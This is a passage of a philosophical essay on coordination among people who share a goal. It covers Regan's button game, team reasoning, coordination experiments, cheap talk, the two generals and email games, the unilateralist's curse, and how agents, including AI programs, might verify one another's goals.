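Gauthier might reply that each person can expect the other to follow the principle because both are rational. Sugden compares this with believing in an authoritative book that gives the uniquely rational choice for every game. If such a book existed and everyone trusted it, its advice would have to be an equilibrium, since otherwise someone would do better by ignoring it. But many books would pass this test, including one that advises Whiff and Poof not to push, since that is an equilibrium too.

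Anyone would think that book worse than one that advised them both to push. It is worse because the two of them could do better together, but that does not help a person who takes his partner's act as given. Sugden concludes that neither act-utilitarianism nor common knowledge that everyone is individually rational can justify Gauthier's principle.

The philosopher Paul Weirich argues that strategic reasoning leads people to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. He assumes that they have some knowledge about themselves but doesn't explain how they acquired it. Lewis's reply to Hodgson also needed a premise that isn't part of the description of two act-utilitarians.

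### Asking "what should we do?"

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach responded with a different account of reasoning, called team reasoning, in which a person works out which combination of acts would be best for the team and then does her part in it. Without first estimating what Poof will do, a team reasoner in Whiff's position compares the four possible combinations, sees that both pushing is best, and pushes because that is his part.

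Team reasoners need not be utilitarians, or even unselfish. Sugden's footballers might want the goal for the sake of the club or for a bonus that everyone gets if the team wins, and they face the same problem either way. Player A shows that wanting the same thing doesn't make someone a team reasoner. A team reasoner must also think of himself as part of a group that acts, which Natalie Gold and other writers on the theory call group identification.

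So we still need to explain why Whiff should reason in this way and why he should think that Poof will. Sugden finds an answer to the first question in Schelling's work. People who follow a theory of rational choice should do at least as well as they could without it, and a theory that leaves two people unable to choose 10 over 6 fails this test.

The second is harder, as Sugden shows by way of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which defended a form of reasoning for prisoners' dilemmas that resembles team reasoning. Gauthier's co-operator does her part in a joint plan provided she is assured that the others will do theirs. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be this sort of co-operator, but Sugden points out that the argument works only if there are enough co-operators and people can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. Similarly, becoming a team reasoner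 who always pushes would benefit Whiff as an individual only if Poof were likely enough to push.

### Partners who may not be reasoning as a team

Bacharach allowed for the possibility that any member of a team may fail to reason as a member. Pacuit and Roy discuss this as unreliable team interaction in their lecture slides, *Individual and Collective Agency* (2010). A team reasoner then looks for the plan that is best for the team, given that some members may not carry it out.

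Suppose that Whiff and Poof each have a chance *w* of reasoning as a team member, independently of each other, and that either of them will not push if he isn't reasoning in this way. They have two plans worth comparing:

1. If team reasoners push, both push with probability *w*² and the total is 10. Neither pushes with probability (1 − *w*)² and the total is 6. Otherwise one pushes alone and the total is 0. The expected total is 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)².
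2. If team reasoners don't push, nobody pushes, and the total is 6 for certain.

Pushing is the better plan if 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)² > 6. This simplifies to 16*w*² > 12*w*, or *w* > 3/4. Pushing has an expected value of 6.64 at *w* = 0.8 but only 5.44 at *w* = 0.7.

This is twice the threshold of 3/8 that Whiff faces when he takes Poof's behaviour as given, and the same ratio holds in all games of this kind. If matching on the better option is worth *B*, matching on the worse one is worth *W*, and failing to match is worth nothing, an individual should choose the better option when the chance that her partner will do so exceeds *W*/(*B* + *W*), whereas the team does better to aim for *B* when *w* exceeds 2*W*/(*B* + *W*). Pacuit and Roy use a game in which two people get 3 each if both work hard, 1 each if neither does, and nothing if only one does.

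| | Better match | Worse match | Individual's threshold | Team's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard work** | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Whiff and Poof** | 10 | 6 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Footballers** | 11 | 10 | 10/21 | 20/21 |

If a footballer who isn't thinking as part of the team always goes left, the team should plan to go right only if each player is more than 95 per cent reliable. If both players go right instead of left, their chance of a goal rises by only one percentage point, but if they go different ways they have no chance.

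Between the two thresholds, people can get stuck with a bad plan. Suppose *w* is 1/2, and Whiff, a team reasoner, believes that Poof will push if he is one too. Whiff should then push, since 1/2 is above 3/8. But if both reason this way, their expected total in advance is 4, whereas planning never to push would have given them 6.

It also matters when they judge the plan. If Whiff knows that he is reasoning as a team member, he no longer has to allow for his own unreliability. The plan to push is then worth 10*w* to him, against 6 for not pushing, so it looks better when *w* exceeds 0.6. At 0.7 he would want the plan to be "push", although "don't push" would have been the better choice in advance, because the advance calculation also counts the cases in which Whiff fails to reason as a member and Poof pushes alone.

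### Team reasoning and co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's co-operators also ask what their group should do. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate and know it, team reasoning and co-operative utilitarianism both lead them to push. The theories differ on how to treat people who are not willing.

Simple team reasoning produces an outcome worth 0 if Whiff pushes and Poof isn't reasoning as part of a team. Bacharach's solution is a plan that accounts for the chance of such a failure. Regan instead requires Whiff to identify his fellow co-operators before choosing a plan.

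At *w* = 0.8, Bacharach's best plan has an expected total of 6.64. If each partner could tell whether the other was a co-operator, both would push in the 64 per cent of cases where both were, and neither would push in the rest, giving an expected total of (0.64 × 10) + (0.36 × 6), or 8.56. At *w* = 0.7 it would be 7.96, compared with 6 under Bacharach's best plan, which is for neither to push. But Bacharach describes what people can do with the evidence they have, whereas Regan describes what they would achieve if their beliefs about each other were correct.

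The theories also have different purposes. Regan's is a moral theory that requires everyone to be ready to co-operate. Bacharach treats group identification as something that may or may not happen to a person, depending on how she sees her situation. On his account, someone who never thinks of the pair as "we" needn't have made a mistake. Regan would say she had failed to do what morality requires if her partner was willing and she could have joined him.

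### How well people match without talking

In practice, people do quite well in games like the footballers', which Sugden says most ordinary people find very easy. People also do well when the outcomes are equally good and only salience distinguishes them. Schelling's evidence for this came from what he called an unscientific sample, but Sugden, Judith Mehta and Chris Starmer confirmed the finding in 1994 in controlled experiments that paid people for matching each other's choices.

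Bacharach thought that people might solve both kinds of game in the same way. Suppose two people see a picture of nine triangles and a circle, and they get a prize if they each mark the same object. If nothing distinguishes one triangle from another, a player can pick any object at random, pick any triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both pick any object, they will match one time in ten, and if both pick any triangle, they will match one time in nine. If both choose the circle, they will always match. Marking the circle is therefore the best plan, and a team reasoner will follow it, even though the circle is no better than a triangle as an object to mark.

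But people could also match without asking what "we" should do, because they share expectations about each other's first impressions. In what economists call cognitive hierarchy theory, some people mark whatever first catches their eye, and others mark what they think will catch most people's eye.

The two explanations lead to different choices in some games. Suppose there are four options, and matching on any of the first three is worth 10 while matching on the fourth is worth 9. If nothing distinguishes the first three, two people who aim for 10 will match only a third of the time, for an expected 3.3. A team reasoner will therefore choose the fourth option and get 9. A player who thinks her partner will be drawn to the larger number will instead choose one of the 10s.

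*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory. One strongly supported the first theory and the other supported the second. Some people probably match because they reason as a team, but it would be rash to say that people do so in general.

*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) raises a simpler possibility, that players treat every choice their partner could make as equally likely and choose the best reply. Whiff and Poof would both push whether they reasoned this way or as a team, so their success would not show which method they used. Regan's lopsided version of the game would separate the two explanations, because there Poof would push if he reasoned as part of a team but not if he treated Whiff's acts as equally likely.

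### Fifteen people and the weakest link

All of these games involve a pair. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 students who could not communicate. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + (0.20 × the lowest effort anyone chose) − (0.10 × her own effort).

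Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, because working harder than the rest cost a student 10 cents a step with no gain, and working less hard reduced her pay by lowering the minimum. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the students learned the lowest effort in the group.

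Under both Gauthier's principle and payoff dominance, players should choose 7. Crawford reports that the students' choices varied widely at first and then quickly fell. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent were choosing 1.

The players understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, choosing 7, the highest effort, could no longer lose anyone money, and 84 per cent chose it in the first round. By the fifth round 96 per cent did, although one player choosing a lower number is enough to lower the group's minimum. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. Their recent success with high effort had not given them enough confidence in each other to keep choosing it.

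The size of the group made a large difference. When the same two students played together throughout, 90 per cent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. In a related experiment, earnings depended on the median effort in a group, usually of nine. With few exceptions, those groups settled within ten rounds on their initial median, even when everyone would have earned more at 7. This accidental precedent helped them coordinate but kept them from the best outcome.

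These students did not have one common goal, because they kept their own earnings. They all did best if everyone chose 7, but a student who chose 1 while another chose 7 earned 60 cents more than her partner. Fifteen utilitarians playing the same game would each care only about the total.

Raising one's effort by one step, from 1 to 2 for example, costs 10 cents and raises the minimum only if all fourteen others have chosen at least the higher level. A selfish player gains 20 cents if the minimum rises, so she should take the step if she thinks the chance of that is greater than 1/2. A utilitarian counts 20 cents for each of the fifteen players, or $3.00, so she should take it if she thinks the chance is greater than 1/30.

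The utilitarians' shared goal makes their problem much easier, but all fourteen people still have to do their part. If each of the others independently has the same chance of doing so, a selfish player has reason to join in only if that chance is above 95 per cent, and a utilitarian only if it is above 78 per cent. The utilitarian's threshold rises from 25 per cent in a pair to about 95 per cent in a group of a hundred, because the benefit of success grows in proportion to the size of the group while the chance that everyone does their part shrinks much faster.

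If each of the fifteen is nearly certain that someone else will choose 1, they should all choose 1. They will all have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but the total will be $10.50 when it could have been $19.50. They would have to be far more pessimistic than the students were to stay at 1, since each of them should move up if they think there is a better than 1 in 30 chance that all the others will.

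## What a promise or agreement adds when the goal is already shared

The students in the weakest-link experiment could not talk to each other, and neither can Whiff and Poof. Talking seems the obvious remedy. If each hears the other say "I will push," it is hard to see what could still go wrong.

In *The Inadequacy of Act-Utilitarianism*, Regan points out that people often have no chance to talk, or would lose more by arranging a conversation than they would gain from it. Nobody could gather everyone who might cross a lawn, for example. He then allows Whiff and Poof to talk freely and agree to push, and asks what act-utilitarianism requires once they are at their buttons. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it, and the same is true of Poof. They satisfy the theory whether both keep the agreement or both break it, so the theory is as indeterminate as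 it was before they spoke.

### Does the agreement change what they expect?

A defender of act-utilitarianism will reply that people who have made an agreement expect each other to keep it. Regan answers that Whiff's expectations are irrelevant on the objective version of the theory, as he did to the idea that Whiff could treat Poof's acts as equally likely. Expectations could also affect the results directly, since people dislike being let down, but Regan assumes that nobody in his example would be disappointed.

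The defender can also argue that the agreement actually makes Poof more likely to push, which would matter even on the objective version. Regan replies that nobody has yet given a reason to think so. If an agreement must by definition change expectations, then perhaps Whiff and Poof can't make one, even if they use the right words.

The defender's reply works better on the expected-value version, because the agreement only has to raise Whiff's estimate of the chance that Poof will push above 3/8. But Regan notes that they may not start from a neutral position. Suppose they agree to push after facing the buttons once before without talking, when neither pushed. Each did the best he could given what the other did, so each comes to the agreement with some reason to expect the other not to push again.

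Suppose the first round left each of them thinking it 10 per cent likely that the other would push, and the agreement raises this to 30 per cent. That is still below the 3/8 threshold, so neither pushes. If each works out how the other is reasoning, he becomes even surer that the other won't push. Singer and Mackie thought this kind of reasoning would turn a slight effect into a large one, but here it strengthens the effect of the precedent, and the agreement fails. If the agreement had raised the estimate to 40 per cent, the same reasoning would have led both of them to push.

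### Relying on a general practice

Perhaps Whiff should keep the agreement even if Poof breaks it, because doing so would strengthen people's general confidence in agreements. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff produces 6 fewer units of value by pushing than by not pushing, so the extra confidence would have to be worth more than 6 units. Regan accepts that it might be, in a society where people generally keep their agreements. Where people generally ignore them, one kept agreement would hardly change what anyone expects, so Whiff should not push if Poof doesn't.

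It is hard to blame everyone else for creating a society in which agreements count for nothing, because each of them, like Whiff, is surrounded by people who ignore agreements and cannot change this alone. Regan also doubts that Whiff could inspire others by his example. Other act-utilitarians would see that nothing justified his pushing except its supposed effect on them, and they would probably regard it as an aberration.

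Agreements don't help people coordinate if everyone ignores them. They would still help if everyone reliably did the opposite of what they had agreed, because Whiff and Poof could agree *not* to push and then both push. Lewis makes a parallel point that a consistent liar is as informative as someone who always tells the truth.

### Keeping every agreement

In 1973 the philosopher Norbert Hoerster proposed judging Whiff's agreements together instead of one at a time. Keeping one agreement may do no good, but keeping all of them might teach people to rely on him, and act-utilitarianism would then require him to keep them all. Regan sees two difficulties with this proposal and says Hoerster was aware of both.

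Whiff's family and close colleagues would notice his record, but a stranger who deals with him once would not. So Hoerster's argument shows at most that act-utilitarians would keep agreements with people they know well.

Act-utilitarianism may also be unable to require a whole series of acts. Suppose Whiff will make twenty agreements with a neighbour. Keeping any of the first ten loses 1 unit compared with breaking it, but if he keeps all ten, the neighbour will start to rely on him, and keeping each of the last ten will gain 5. Keeping all twenty gains 50 − 10, or 40 units. But if he is going to give up after the third, keeping the first three loses 3 units and gains nothing.

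Whether Whiff should keep today's agreement depends on what he will do later. He can influence his later choices, but he can't make them now. Philosophers call Whiff at a particular time a "time-slice" of Whiff. His time-slices face the same problem with each other as Whiff and Poof do. If he breaks all twenty agreements, every time-slice has done the best it could given what the others did.

Hoerster replied that these are the acts of one agent, and that act-utilitarianism applies to the whole person. Regan thinks this begs the question. He would treat the time-slices like separate people, and he points out that whenever the person as a whole did badly, at least one time-slice must have violated an adaptable theory.

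Regan concludes that whether act-utilitarianism requires people to keep their agreements depends on whether people generally keep them. They generally do, so a defender might wonder why this matters. Regan replies that a good consequentialist theory should ensure that people have such a useful practice, whereas act-utilitarianism has to regard it as "a happy accident". This is a fair complaint about the theory, but someone deciding what to do on Saturday can use the practice just as well if it is an accident.

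### Agreements as evidence

Gibbard's tennis players do this when they rely on their society's record of keeping such agreements. Suppose again that a game is worth 10, a wasted trip is worth 0 and any other use of the afternoon is worth 1. If people have turned up on eight of the last ten such occasions, each player can estimate about an 80 per cent chance that the other will come. Going then has an expected value of 8, so both go and add another success to the record. If people had stayed away on the last fifty occasions, both players would be right to stay away too, and would add another failure.

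The agreement works by putting today's game in the same class as the earlier ones. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* explains that, on Lewis's account of precedent, the more closely a problem resembles one people have already solved, the more reason each has to expect the others to solve it the same way. Piper objects that Gibbard and Lewis both assume the players have the same information, which lets each expect the other to reach the same answer. This limits the account, because if one player counts everyone's agreements and the other counts only those between friends, they may reach different estimates, and neither can assume that the other will reason as he does.

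According to Regan, act-utilitarians' promises pass on information in a short, conventional form and make one pattern of behaviour stand out. This is close to Singer's view of promises as sincere predictions. On Regan's view, agreements do not bind anyone, and promises can do both things even if everyone knows that people will break them whenever breaking them is best.

He thinks followers of his theory need no promises in principle, since to satisfy it they must already have correctly identified who will co-operate. In practice, though, promises would help them exchange information quickly and settle on one of several equally good plans.

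### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and do not bind the sender. Their theory contains a close counterpart to Regan's abortive agreement. Suppose Whiff chooses his words without regard to what he is going to do, and Poof ignores them. Neither can improve matters by changing alone, because Poof would learn nothing by listening and Whiff would still be ignored if he told the truth. This is therefore an equilibrium, which economists call "babbling".

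Clark, Kay and Sefton explain in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (1997) that letting players talk does not remove any of the equilibria a game already had. Whiff and Poof can talk and still not push. Harsanyi and Selten thought that free communication might not be enough to get players to the best equilibrium, so they made payoff dominance part of their definition of rational play.

But babbling is a strange way for two people who share a language to behave, and the economist Joseph Farrell looked for reasons a listener should believe some announcements. Suppose Whiff says that he will do something. Farrell and Matthew Rabin called his announcement self-committing if, once Poof believed it and responded accordingly, Whiff would do best by keeping his word. They called it self-signalling if Whiff would want Poof to believe it only when it was true. An announcement that is both seems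 highly credible.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that announcing an equilibrium can be uninformative. The payoffs below have the structure he had in mind. Each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second, and each of you cares only about your own.

| | She takes the risk | She plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the risk** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
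| **You play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If you tell her that you will take the risk and she believes you, she will take it too, and you will do best by keeping your word, since you get 9 by taking the risk and 8 by playing safe. But suppose you privately intend to play safe. You will get 8 if she takes the risk and 7 if she doesn't, so you would still like her to take it. You would therefore tell her you were taking the risk whether or not you meant to, and she learns nothing from hearing it.

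Farrell found this argument compelling if players choose their act before their message. If they choose the act afterwards, he thought the matter was unclear, and he and Rabin suspected that talking would help a lot anyway.

Aumann's problem can't arise for Whiff and Poof. If Whiff intends not to push, the total is 0 if Poof pushes and 6 if he doesn't, so Whiff doesn't want Poof to push. If Whiff intends to push, he wants Poof to push too. So when Whiff says "I will push", he wants Poof to believe it only if it is true.

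The same reasoning applies to every common-interest game. Because Whiff and Poof rank the outcomes in the same way, Poof's best response to anything Whiff does is also the response Whiff would choose for him. So Whiff always does best if Poof knows what Whiff is going to do. The reasoning also comes to apply to Aumann's own game once the players care about the total payoff. The totals are 18 if both take the risk, 14 if neither does and 8 if only one does, so a player who intended to play safe would want the other to play safe too.

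Sharing a goal removes partners' motive to mislead each other about their own acts but, as Regan objected to Mackie, it does not give them a common language. Even if they have one and Whiff says he will push, he should do so only if he thinks there is more than a 3/8 chance that Poof will push after hearing him.

### What people do after talking

Experiments with people support Aumann's distinction. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) studied a game in which one option paid the same whatever the other player did, and a riskier option paid more if both chose it. According to a summary by Clark and colleagues, almost all pairs reached the better equilibrium when both players announced their intentions before choosing. Announcements by only one player were much less effective.

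Clark and colleagues then compared that game with one that had Aumann's structure. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester to play ten rounds for money, with a different partner each time. In half the sessions, players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." before each choice, and the instructions made clear that they could choose something else.

| | Safe option pays the same whatever the partner does | Aumann's structure |
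|---|---|---|
| **Both took the risk, without talk** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both took the risk, with talk** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **Choices did not match, without talk** | 30% | 27% |
| **Choices did not match, with talk** | 13.5% | 47% |
| **Took the risk after both had announced it** | over 96% | under 50% |

Players made similar announcements in both games. Across all the sessions with talk, 66 per cent announced the risky option in the first round and 88 per cent by the fourth. But those who announced it then chose it 87 per cent of the time in the first game and only 45 per cent in the game with Aumann's structure. It was therefore reasonable to doubt an announcement in Aumann's game, and players who trusted one often lost by it, which is why talking made mismatches more common.

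These players were earning money for themselves, so neither game is the same as Whiff and Poof's. The first is closer, because a player who intended to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading her partner. An act-utilitarian in her position would have something to lose by it. Even so, 30 per cent of the pairs in the first game did not reach the better outcome after talking. Nearly nine-tenths of the safe choices came after at least one player had announced the safe option, so most of the failures happened because the players had not reached an agreement, rather than because someone broke one.

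### A delivery that does not arrive

An agreement can also hold people to a plan after one of them has acted on it. Suppose Asha promises Bruno a delivery worth 10. To take it, Bruno has to turn away another supplier, whose goods would have been worth 4, and he does. Then someone else offers Asha a job worth 7 that she can do only if she abandons the delivery. She wrongly thinks Bruno can still get the other supplier's goods.

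| | Bruno still has his fallback | Bruno has given it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Asha delivers** | 10 | 10 |
| **Asha takes the other job** | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 |

Asha thinks she is choosing 11 over 10, so she takes the job, and the total is 7. She and Bruno want exactly the same thing, and she acted in good faith, but because she falsely believed that Bruno still had his fallback, the total is 3 units lower than if she had not taken the job. Even if she had been uncertain, taking the job would have had the higher expected value as long as she thought it more than 3/4 likely that he still had it.

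If Asha always had correct information, she would leave only for a job worth more than 10, and Bruno would want her to, so there would be no point in binding her. If she can be wrong, a promise she could not break would save 3 units when she was mistaken about a job worth 7, but lose 2 units when she had a real chance to do a job worth 12. If these are the only two kinds of case, the promise is better when more than two-fifths of them are mistakes.

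They would do better if Asha promised not to leave unless Bruno released her. If she calls him about the job worth 7, he will tell her that his fallback has gone and ask her to come. If the job is worth 12, he will release her. The results are 10 and 12, the best possible in each case. A self-interested person could use the right to refuse release as a bargaining tool, but because Bruno shares Asha's goal, he has no reason to ask for anything in return or to mislead her about his fallback.

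This depends on her being able to reach him. If she can't, she could leave only when she thinks it better by more than 4 units, which is the most she could be wrong by if she has overlooked the loss of the fallback. She would then deliver if the job is worth 7, since she estimates a gain of 1 from leaving, and go if it is worth 12, since she estimates a gain of 6. The rule does badly if Bruno still has his fallback and the job is worth 9. Leaving would then produce 13 instead of 10, but she stays because her estimated gain is only 3.

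Singer similarly wrote that people need habits of keeping their promises "unless there is a clear disutility in doing so". Liberman adds that promisors are often poor judges of whether breaking a promise would do more good, partly because they tend to favour themselves. Asha doesn't favour herself, but her mistakes could still mostly favour the caller, because she has just heard all about the caller's needs and did not hear Bruno's call to the other supplier.

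### When a promise has nothing left to add

This suggests that if people share a goal, promises matter mainly where someone lacks information or judges badly. We can test this with Cholbi's (2013) *A plethora of promises*, which asks what a promise adds to an act that would be best anyway. In one of its examples, Cecilia would make an excellent mayor, and her likely opponent, Councillor Davis, would be a disaster. She ought to run, and Cholbi thinks she also ought to *promise* to run. Her supporters would stop worrying, Davis might save the cost of a campaign, and she would be less likely to back out, because people generally take their promises seriously and blame those who break them.

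If Cecilia were a flawless act-utilitarian and everyone knew it, most of these benefits would disappear. She would not need a promise to strengthen her resolve, and the prospect of blame would not change what she did. A promise would reassure only supporters who weren't sure that running was best or that she knew it. Cholbi infers that utilitarians must make a great many promises, which he considers a serious problem for them. The problem is smaller for people who know each other's goals and circumstances well, since they need less reassurance.

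Someone might still think that a promise matters for its own sake. Liberman discusses an example from W. D. Ross in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought that we should keep the promise unless breaking it would produce much more good. But an act-utilitarian who had received the promise and knew these figures would release the promisor at once. People would disagree about the case only if they disagreed about whether the total good is all that matters.

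Whiff and Poof don't fit this conclusion as well. They can know everything about the buttons and each other's goals, make no mistakes, and still do better with an agreement than without one. Neither has overlooked a fact about what the other will do, because neither has decided yet. By agreeing, they make a decision that each can then know about. An agreement can help two flawless act-utilitarians about to collide on a pavement in the same way, as long as both treat a word from either of them as settling which way each will step.

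## What verifying another agent's goal does and does not settle

So far we have assumed that Whiff and Poof know each other's goal. Real agents would have to find out, and an assurance is weak evidence from someone whose motives are in doubt. Suppose instead that each can confirm the other's goal without taking its word for it, and that neither goal will ever change. Whiff inspects Poof and finds that Poof wants only the best total.

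Verifying Poof's goal doesn't settle what he will do. Poof might wrongly believe that the total is 10 if neither pushes and 6 if both do. He might have the numbers right but decide by guessing what Whiff will do and choosing the best reply, while Whiff hoped for a partner who asks what the two of them should do. Or he might come from a place where people have always left such buttons alone, and expect Whiff to leave his alone too. Whiff therefore has to verify Poof's beliefs, his decision procedure and the convention he follows, as well as his goal.

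Knowing the convention would help Whiff most. If he knew that Poof's habit was to push, he should push too, even if Poof were selfish and pushed for fun. If he verifies only Poof's goal, he still does not know whether Poof will push, just as at the start of the example.

Even verifying another agent's goal is difficult at present. AI systems seem the best candidates, since a program can be read in a way that a person can't. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe agents as having "only partial access to one another" in most practical settings. One agent may be able to question another without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or may know little more than that the same company made them both. Even an agent with access to the weights would still have to work out the other's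 goal from them.

### Two generals and a messenger

Suppose Whiff and Poof each verify the other's goal, but neither knows that the other has checked. They could tell each other. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why this can't make it common knowledge that both have checked if messages can go astray.

In the two generals puzzle, A and B are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back to confirm. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A then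 has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack if either does, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. So the plan would work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B would have to attack without ever having been told of the attack.

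Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if delivery isn't guaranteed, no exchange of messages can turn a fact into common knowledge. Whiff and Poof therefore can't make their verified goals common knowledge by writing to each other. They might have that common knowledge from the start, though. Halpern and Moses note that computers can have some information simply because they belong to a system, just as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. A developer could build two agents with the same goal and the knowledge that they share it.

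The generals fail because they require certainty, but an act-utilitarian who maximizes expected value does not require it. Suppose one message in ten is lost. Whiff writes "I will push" and pushes, and Poof pushes if he gets the message. They are no longer guaranteed to coordinate, but the expected total is 9, compared with 6 if neither pushes.

### The electronic mail game

Accepting good odds doesn't always enable people to coordinate, however. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes players who maximise expected value, exchange many messages, and still behave as though they had exchanged none. His game can be retold with the two generals and different numbers.

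The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only A's scouts can tell which. If both generals attack a weak enemy, each gains 10. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 20, and one who stays in camp gets 0. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically sends B's a message. The computers then automatically confirm every message they receive until one is lost. Each message has a 1/10 chance of being lost. Each general can see how many messages his own computer has sent.

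1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5) or it is weak and the message went astray (0.05). The chance that it is weak is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, so B stays in camp.
2. Suppose A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went astray (0.1) or B's confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that B received nothing is 0.1/0.19, or 53 per cent, and in that case B will stay. Even if B would otherwise attack, attacking is worth (0.47 × 10) − (0.53 × 20), or about −5.8, to A. He stays, although he knows the enemy is weak.
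3. Suppose B has received a message, confirmed it and heard no more. There is a 53 per cent chance that his confirmation went astray, which leaves A in the position just described. So B stays as well.

The same reasoning applies after fifty messages. By then both generals know the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, yet neither attacks. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, they could attack together and neither would have a reason to back out.

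But each of these generals cares only about his own gains and losses. Suppose instead that each has verified that the other wants the best total. Against a weak enemy, the total is 20 if both attack, −20 if one does and 0 if neither does. A selfish general should attack if he thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to, but one who cares about the total needs only a probability above 1/3, because he also minds the loss if his colleague attacks alone. At step 2, A puts the chance that B got his message at 47 per cent, which is too low for a selfish general to attack but high enough for a utilitarian one.

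The utilitarian generals can therefore follow the plan "attack if you know the enemy is weak", which yields an average total of 16 when the enemy is weak. Their shared goal breaks the chain, but it doesn't determine which plan they follow. If each expects the other to stay in camp regardless of the messages, both are right to stay. With these numbers, the chain also returns if a lone attack would lose more than 180, nine times the value of a joint attack.

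How the players get the news also matters. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, so neither is always one message behind the other. If the mediator writes to each general separately and one letter in ten is lost, a general who receives a letter thinks it 90 per cent likely that the other has one too. If the other attacks only on receiving a letter, the expected payoff from attacking is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20), or 7, even for a selfish general.

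### Good intentions and independent mistakes

The generals agree on what a joint attack would be worth. People who share a goal often disagree about what an action would be worth, and this can do harm even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can act alone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will do so if she judges that it would do more good than harm.

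Suppose any one of five people can take a step that would in fact be harmful, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the harm happens 41 per cent of the time. Nobody has to be selfish or especially careless for this to happen, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The same arithmetic applies if all five have to take part in something good and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a committee that can't meet unless every member turns up.

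Inspecting these people's goals would reveal nothing wrong. Sharing their evidence might help, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that well-briefed people often still disagree, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information. Robert Aumann's theorem is more encouraging in principle. It shows that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. But these conditions concern beliefs, and people who share a goal needn't meet them.

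Another remedy needs no communication. Each person can suppose that her judgement is the deciding one, which would mean that everyone else had judged the step harmful. She should then act only if her estimate is more than slightly favourable. In one model from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of a step and the error in each person's estimate both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four. But the right cut-off for each person depends on the cut-offs the others use, so she has to know their decision procedure as well as their goal.

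Or they could agree to go ahead only if three of the five approve. With the same error rates, the chance of a harmful step falls from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This works only if the dissenters respect the vote, including any who are sure that the others are mistaken and that acting alone would do more good.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to discouraging lone action in general, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. The arithmetic is compatible with this objection. If a step is good and each of five people has an independent, even chance of seeing that it is, somebody will take it 97 per cent of the time. Whether lone action does more good than harm overall depends on how many of the steps that tempt people are good, and on how bad the others are.

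### A partner who would comply whatever you did

Suppose Whiff has also verified Poof's beliefs and that Poof decides as an act-utilitarian. Whiff still can't assume that if he pushes, Poof will too. Regan objected that this inference requires that Poof would comply with act-utilitarianism whatever Whiff did. He called such an agent a perfect act-utilitarian and found it paradoxical that two of them should each determine the other's act.

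Regan gives two further reasons for not discussing perfect act-utilitarians. First, nobody has ever been one, because human beings make mistakes. Second, act-utilitarianism's ideal is a world in which everyone satisfies it, not one in which everyone would also have satisfied it however the others had behaved. The first reason applies less to computer programs. A programmer could write a program to play Poof that works out what Whiff will do and gives the best reply, and anyone could confirm this by reading the code.

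If Whiff's program is simply "push", this Poof runs it, sees the result and pushes. If it is "don't push", he doesn't push. In both cases he is as perfect as Regan requires. But if Whiff's program also works by running the other agent's program, Regan's paradox becomes a computation that never finishes, because Poof's program runs Whiff's, which runs Poof's, and so on without end.

### Copies

Exact copies avoid the loop. If Whiff and Poof are two runs of the same program, with the same input and no randomness, they will do the same thing. The outcomes in which only one pushes are then impossible, leaving only those worth 10 and 6.

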